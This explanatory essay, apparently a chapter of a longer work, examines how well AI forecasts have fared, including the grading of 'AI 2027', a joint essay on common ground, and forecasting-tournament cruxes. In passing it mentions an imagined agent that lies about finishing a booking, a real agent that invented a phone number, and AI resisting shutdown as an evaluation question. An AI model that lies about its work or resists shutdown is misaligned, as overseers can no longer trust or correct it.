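In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won his bet but denied that AI had mastered the underlying skill. He argued that companies could have trained on the prompts, which had been public for three years. This objection is reasonable, and writing new prompts after a model's release would meet it. Marcus also asked the same model to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. He offered Alexander a new bet, predicting that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

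### Kokotajlo's first scenario

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described the next five years year by year, including the spread of chatbots and models that work through a problem in text. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that someone who missed the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander had reason to be generous, since he was introducing a project that he and Kokotajlo had written together. But Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, also thinks it has held up surprisingly well, and grants that the optimists have the better forecasting record on AI abilities. The forecast was clearly wrong about AI propaganda, which Kokotajlo acknowledges has been less effective than he feared.

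Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario gave no probabilities, so it cannot be scored by squared error, and whether it "held up well" is partly a matter of taste. Many people wrote about the future of AI that year, and readers remember the scenario that came closest. Kokotajlo's is detailed enough that luck is unlikely to explain all of its success, but his record would be more convincing if it included every forecast he had made. The State of AI Report does list all its forecasts, and counts 33 of the 69 it has made since 2018 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

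### Grading "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put numbers on much of their second scenario, *AI 2027*. In February 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast each quantity was moving compared with the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65 per cent, so a year of real time brought about eight months of the scenario's progress. The team reached this figure by averaging by category, because nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent.

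The overall figure combines measures that behaved very differently. The table adds Todd's comparison for September 2026.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
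| A company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The team's forecast for the software benchmark was poor. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from autumn 2025, called a score of 82 per cent that September remarkably close to the forecast, but that score came from a setting in which the model makes several attempts and submits the best. Models had also reached 72 per cent before the forecast, so the team was predicting a gain of 13 points within months. By its own count, the gain was 2.5 points. Respondents to a 2025 survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse also guessed too high, expecting 88 per cent by the end of the year when the result was 81.

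Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark, because customers have to pay. It has grown faster than the scenario predicted, but the studies of programmers show that this does not mean customers' own output has grown as fast.

The rest of the scenario depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Critics of the 65 per cent figure pointed out in spring 2026 that the team had scored itself at only 17 per cent on this measure. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the score was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point, and that the speed-up was growing about as quickly as they had expected. That is a fair explanation, but it also means they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when they wrote the scenario.

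Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which put events five months ahead of the scenario. In their model, which was less than three months old, the chance of this was under 4 per cent even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group. If the estimate is right, their squared error was at least 0.92, almost as bad as the superforecasters' on the Olympiad, and they too underestimated progress. However, METR would not have been surprised by a much smaller acceleration, so the team's August forecast may prove less wrong than the team thought in November.

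### The most likely year and the median year

Many readers took "AI 2027" to mean that its authors expected AGI in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

A forecast's most likely year and its median year can be years apart. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 10 per cent in 2030, and spreads the remaining 43 per cent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, even though this person sees an 80 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive then. The median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50 per cent.

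Pinker distinguishes the modal forecast for building AGI, which was 2027, from the longer median forecasts. But he mentions 2027, "about six weeks from now", directly after Alexander's odds of human extinction. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

The distinction changes how to grade the scenario. If its authors' medians were later than 2027, they thought progress would probably be slower than in the scenario, so progress at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace was not a serious failure of their forecast. For the same reason, they cannot claim full credit for the title if AGI does arrive in 2027. They could have prevented much of the confusion by choosing another title.

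Their medians have also moved in both directions. They moved later during 2025, but in April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the authors' timelines slightly and introduced revenue and programmers' speed-up as evidence, partly because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to automated coding. By November the whole team expected AI in 2027 that could replace the best human researchers. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but these changes make it important to judge each forecast as it stood on its date, rather than choose the version that came closest.

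### From next year to the next decade

The optimists' better record on AI abilities is a good reason to take their forecasts for the next year or two seriously, but it supports their longer forecasts much less. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views about risks over the rest of the century. Extending trends also beat most individuals, so a forecaster could have done well on AI by picking the right trend and extending it. That skill is little help in predicting when a trend will change, or whether automated research will keep accelerating once it starts. "AI 2027" describes roughly two years of familiar progress followed by an intelligence explosion, and events so far have mostly tested its forecasts for the period before the explosion.

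Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how well they do on less ordinary ones.

Economic results so far are barely a test of either side's forecasts, because most people on both sides expected little change by now. Some have therefore bet on later years. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted American output per person grows by at least 15 per cent within a year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from a slump does not count. At these odds the bet makes sense for MacAskill's side if the probability of winning is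 above 20 per cent, so taking it does not imply that they think explosive growth is likely.

The writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the economy would stay "normal" until February 2029. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes his reason, that economic figures can be measured and "AGI" cannot. But *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* reports that one of deBoer's terms allows unemployment of up to 18 per cent, higher than at the worst of the pandemic, so that condition could still be met if AI caused the deepest jobs crisis since the 1930s.

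The next large batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

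## How much the two sides agree on

In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strongly held differences about the next few years and found none. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, hosted the workshop. Kapoor attended, as did the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027". All of them were surprised by the result.

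Carlini then drafted an account of what the two sides agreed on, and Larsen, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Kapoor and Narayanan rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025. It lists eleven points of agreement, though the authors say they still disagree "wildly" about the long run.

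### Forecasts, conditional claims and policies

| Kind | What the authors agreed |
|---|---|
| Forecasts | AI will soon saturate most existing benchmarks. It may still fail regularly at mundane tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade. AI will matter at least as much as the internet. |
| Conditional claims | AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Strong AGI in the near future would not be a normal technology. |
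| Policies | Treat alignment as unsolved. Keep AI away from important decisions and critical systems. Require transparency, audits and reports. Build expertise in government. Welcome the spread of AI through the economy. Watch for a secret intelligence explosion. |

Saturating a benchmark means matching or beating human experts on all its tasks. Alignment means training AI to behave in line with people's values and expectations.

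Both sides can easily accept the conditional claims, because they follow almost directly from the definition of strong AGI. As long as AI can do only some tasks, people can move to the others, and the speed of those tasks limits the rest of the work. A system that can do virtually everything, including learning new jobs, would leave people with no obvious work to move to. Two people can agree on all of this and still expect very different futures. Suppose both think an upheaval by 2035 is 95 per cent likely if strong AGI arrives by then, and 5 per cent likely if it does not. If one gives strong AGI a 60 per cent chance and the other gives it 5 per cent, the first puts the chance of an upheaval at 59 per cent and the second at just under 10 per cent.

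Kapoor and Narayanan think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory by enlarging language models, because it would need feedback from the real world, which takes time. They therefore concede that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Most others in this dispute have never said clearly what would refute their views.

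### The same answer for different reasons

All the authors agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but "probably not" can mean a 40 per cent chance or a 1 per cent chance. "AI 2027" agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo's median was 2030, so he must have thought the chance of an earlier arrival was substantial. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

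Both sides treat the comparison with the internet as a lower limit on AI's importance. Kapoor and Narayanan think that in the long run AI could automate most cognitive tasks, as the industrial revolution automated most physical ones, and that people would still control it and decide how to use it. "AI 2027" predicts that AI will be comparable to the internet for only a short time, and that a technology more important than any before it will arrive soon afterwards.

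The two sides also drew different conclusions from their forecast about benchmarks. Kapoor and Narayanan think the tests have such poor construct validity that saturating them would be weak evidence about jobs. The others accept a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller, and they treat some tests of software and machine-learning work as important evidence about when AI will automate AI research.

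Different reasons matter less for policy, because a law requiring audits works the same way whatever its supporters' reasons. But some of these agreements may not last. "AI 2027" leaves open the possibility of eventually handing important decisions to AI, once someone has rigorously shown that it is aligned or under control. It also predicts that every other form of control will fail as AI becomes superhuman, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect such controls to keep helping. The list also leaves out the most contentious policy, deliberately slowing AI development.

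### The forecasts after one year

The authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would saturate all the ability benchmarks in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps even the third version of ARC-AGI, which was not yet out. No result could disprove a claim that something is possible, but the forecast was bolder than that wording suggests. GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 by September 2026, ahead of the forecast dates, at least with OpenAI's own settings. Kapoor and Narayanan's reservation has held up too, since the models at the top of Epoch AI's index did not meet Epoch's standard for its own staff's work.

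The forecast about mundane tasks runs to the end of 2029. None of the authors would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by then. Their standard for reliability was a human travel agent, who may choose an inconvenient departure time but will not send a customer to London by mistake. They imagined an AI that gets lost on the website, books nothing, and then lies about having finished.

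The closest evidence from 2026 is the CRUX agent that published an iPhone app. Getting through Apple's review is harder than buying a plane ticket, but the agent also invented a phone number, which is the kind of mistake the authors had in mind for a travel-booking agent. A few successful bookings wouldn't refute their claim, because it is about rare disasters. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent goes badly wrong less than once in a thousand bookings, someone would have to watch it make about 3,000 bookings without a disaster.

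Their forecast about science has been the least accurate. They expected that in early 2029 the world would look much as it did in 2025, with people still employed to do most things, and that AI would "not be able to independently discover new science". People still have their jobs, but the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs arrived within about a year. Williams notes that AI also found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software in 2026.

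One defence of the forecast could rest on the word "independently", since people contributed to both proofs. Every mathematician builds on earlier work, though, so this defence is stronger for the Riemann hypothesis, where Alpöge worked alongside Claude, than for Navier–Stokes. Another could be that mathematics is not science, and the forecast has better support outside mathematics. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents wrote when asked to do open-ended AI research. So the forecast still stands for research that depends on choosing good questions and experiments, but for mathematics it looks wrong more than two years before its date.

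Both sides signed that forecast, so neither can use it against the other. It could still be wrong, because both may have made the same mistake, as both groups in the 2022 tournament did when they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

### The authors' new timelines

When "AI 2027" appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By the time of the joint essay, Kokotajlo's had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033. The group's forecasts have since moved earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the horizon needed for automated coding, at an 80 per cent success rate, from three years to one.

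The 2027 forecast that Lifland and colleagues published on 10 November 2026 is for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" and assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Such a system could replace the best human researchers at an AI company and still be bad at running an office, so it is not the same as strong AGI. But Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2027 as well, so he can hardly still think strong AGI is unlikely before 2029.

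On the same day, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a new research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement to get early warning of its effects. In 2025 they had written that they did not discuss self-improvement much because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence, though they admitted that achieving it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. They now want to test the claim on which the other side's forecast depends, though they have not adopted the forecast itself.

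### An eight-week attempt to change minds

The workshop lasted two days. The Forecasting Research Institute had already attempted the same thing over eight weeks in April and May 2023, following the 2022 tournament. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly and asked them to find out why. It published the results in 2024.

Eleven of the participants were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The labels refer to views on AI's danger rather than its progress, but one of the groups' main disagreements was over how soon AI would far exceed human abilities. The sceptics spent more time on the project, a median of 80 hours against 31 for the concerned group.

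The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, but many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

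Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain this result. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. For example, many large mammals died out on most continents after humans reached them. Both are reasonable uses of history, and the choice between them matters more than most facts about current models. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

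### How the institute scored cruxes

The participants proposed questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030, and estimated how each answer would change their forecast of catastrophe. The institute scored the questions in two ways.

The value of information measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer to a question. In the institute's example, a concerned participant puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent. The question is whether an event with a 20 per cent chance will happen. If it does, the risk falls to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, the risk rises to 29.7 per cent. A forecast of 25 per cent leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and the answer would reduce this to about 0.77 bits on average. An oracle that revealed whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all 0.81 bits, so the question is about 5 per cent as informative. At least half the people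 in each group had a question that was at least 5 to 10 per cent as informative as the oracle.

The value of discrimination measures how much an answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. A question can score badly even if both people would learn a lot from the answer, because each forecast already includes what the forecaster expects to learn. For example, if someone's forecast is 25 per cent and they would raise it to 30 if an event they give a 50 per cent chance happened, they must expect to lower it to 20 if it didn't. If the other person gives the event the same chance, their changes also average to zero, so the expected gap stays the same unless one answer would reverse which of them has the higher forecast.

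The gap should shrink only if they disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose the event would raise both people's estimates of the risk, and an outsider splits the difference between the two chances they give it. On average the gap then narrows by

½ × (p₁ − p₂) × (s₁ + s₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the concerned person and the sceptic give the event, and s₁ and s₂ are the differences, in percentage points, between each one's estimates of the risk with and without it. If they give it chances of 60 and 20 per cent, and it makes a difference of 5 points to one and 1 point to the other, the gap narrows by 1.2 points.

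Those numbers are invented, but the institute also found a figure of 1.2 points for its best question. The question was whether METR, then named ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that AI systems had certain kinds of dangerous autonomy, such as the ability to resist being shut down outside a controlled setting. For the median pair of participants, the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5 per cent. Even this question was somewhat vague. One reader asked whether an AI would only need to keep copying itself to rented computers, or would have to break into secure ones.

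### Can evidence by 2030 settle the dispute?

The institute's best question had only a small effect, and the workshop failed, because the two sides expect roughly the same things until 2030 and so cannot expect to learn from those years who is right about the rest of the century. The institute's two groups disagreed mostly about later developments, including how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond.

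However, an average can hide a large change. In the institute's example, the concerned participant saw a one-in-five chance of their estimate falling from 25 per cent to 6.2 per cent. The study was also small, its participants were there because they disagreed, and they could score only the questions they had thought of. People outside the study have changed their minds, as Patel did after seeing what AI could do in mathematics. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their views, so a few people changing their minds might lead others to do the same.

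The two sides also have more to disagree about now. Suppose "AI 2027" gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a sceptic gives it 5 per cent. If it arrives by then, the result favours the paper's forecast by twelve to one. If it does not, the result favours the sceptic's by 95 to 40, or a little more than two to one. An arrival would therefore nearly settle the question, while a miss would count against the paper's forecast without refuting it. The forecast's condition about a deliberate slowdown could also explain a miss, and outsiders may have trouble checking what happened, because the companies holding the decisive evidence keep most of it secret.

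### February 2020 and March 2020

In his 2022 exchange with Pinker, Aaronson wondered why people whose probabilities differed only modestly sounded so far apart. He compared two reactions to the coronavirus. In February 2020, a serious person felt obliged to explain what was wrong with an extrapolation to such an absurd conclusion. In March, the same person concluded that the extrapolation had been right and asked why nobody had started preparing earlier. Aaronson accepted that the February attitude is often the better one, for instance towards the Y2K bug and the many outbreaks that come to nothing. But a single argument or example can be enough to move someone from the February attitude to the March one.

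A small difference in estimated risk can lead to very different behaviour if people act only once a risk passes some threshold. If it is worth preparing for anything with more than a 10 per cent chance, someone who puts the risk at 8 per cent will carry on as usual while someone who puts it at 12 per cent buys supplies, and each will find the other's behaviour baffling. Aaronson himself is an example. In 2022 he was trying not to go past about 26 February, but by September 2026 he plainly had.

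He explains why people who nearly agree can sound like enemies, but the institute's two groups were far apart. Their final forecasts of 20 and 0.12 per cent differ by a factor of about 170, and hardly anyone switched sides during eight weeks of arguments and examples.

Pinker objected that the comparison treats intelligence like a number of infected people. An infection count is indeed much better defined, and epidemiologists know how a virus multiplies. But Aaronson's point requires only something that keeps growing and has consequences, such as the time horizon or AI companies' revenue. People who feel about AI as they did about the virus in March 2020 should also remember that the early growth in cases did not continue for long, partly because people stayed at home. Those who prepared were right to do so, even if they misjudged how cases would grow.

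### Is there a middle ground?

Two months before the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and "AI 2027", and hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. They think AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. If they are right, the speed of progress in the laboratory matters less than most people think, but it would matter more than almost anything else if a capable enough system could remove the outside limits on its power. Because the two sides disagree about what causes AI's effects, averaging their dates does not produce a compromise.

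They are right that the accounts conflict, but a person can be unsure which is correct and coherently give one a 30 per cent chance and the other 70 per cent. Erdil's position is close to this. It is even easier to compromise over what to do, as the two men did when they signed a list with six shared policies.

Their 2026 announcement of STABL instead uses a chart with two axes. The vertical axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between new abilities and their effects.

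At the top left are people who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies there, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to keep society safe. At the bottom right are people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. The top right is the "missing quadrant", where Kapoor and colleagues put STABL. In their medical example, someone at the top left expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, someone at the bottom right replies that clinical trials take years, and someone in the missing quadrant then asks how to make trials faster.

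The chart improves on a single line from optimist to sceptic because it separates what AI could do from what might delay it. But the people who drew it put themselves in the most attractive corner. The top left also poorly describes the "AI 2027" writers who signed the joint essay, since they agreed that AI would spread gradually until strong AGI exists. Marcus is hard to place anywhere on the chart, because he does not expect current methods to transform much but wants new institutions to control them, rather than protection for the old ones.

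### Speed, scale and direction

Williams thinks the two sides agree on more than they seem to. He divides the optimists' view into three claims: that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, that superintelligence will soon follow, and that it will then transform the world very quickly. Each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale, and he thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute only the speed and scale. They suggest that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven, and the transformation more gradual. He also thinks none of these arguments is decisive, so sceptics must accept that the optimists may be right, and governments should take that possibility into account.

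The Forecasting Research Institute's study gives him some support. The sceptics' median forecast of severe harm over the next thousand years was 30 per cent, and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. Severe harm included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The gap between the groups was much smaller than for this century, though the longer question also covered more kinds of harm.

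His claim fits Erdil and Naam well. It fits Kapoor and Narayanan less well, because they decline to make predictions beyond a certain point. They compare themselves to people at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen electricity or computers. It fits Pinker, whom Williams names as a responsible sceptic, worst. Pinker thinks the word "superintelligence" refers to nothing in particular, so his disagreement is about direction rather than timing.

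Being right about direction may also be less useful than Williams suggests. Someone who predicted in 1900 that people would walk on the moon within five years would have been right about the direction, but a government that planned around the forecast would have wasted a lot of money. Schools, tax systems and professions can adapt along the way if AI takes fifty years to automate most cognitive work, but they mostly can't if it takes three.

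### What Pinker and Alexander agree on

In his September letter, Pinker told Alexander that "We agree on almost everything", including a commitment to rationality and to effective altruism, at least in its original, lower-case form. Pinker also accepts that AI has real dangers. Alexander accepts that AI progress will level off eventually and that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, though he wanted one for other reasons. Both accept the g factor in people.

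In Robbins's satire, Ayn Rand tells the two men they agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. This is mostly fair, but the agreement about a ban is conditional. As Robbins goes on to mention, Alexander thinks that if alignment research falls short, the alternative is a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours.

Pinker and Alexander also agree on regulation for different reasons, as with several points in the joint essay. Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they cause, which makes sense whether AI improves quickly or slowly. Alexander wants limits on computing power, which make much more sense if extra computation leads to something dangerous. They also disagree about what people will do. Pinker finds it reassuring that AI depends on chips and electricity that humans supply, while Alexander expects humans to hand over control.

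Robbins also quotes Pinker dismissing Alexander's odds of extinction as "moods with decimal points". But Pinker wrote in September that he shared Alexander's appreciation of bets, as long as they are about verifiable predictions. A bet on extinction wouldn't work, because nobody could collect if it happened. Pinker and Alexander could instead bet on whether, by an agreed date, one model will both learn an ordinary office job as quickly as a new employee and drive a car, with Pinker betting against it.
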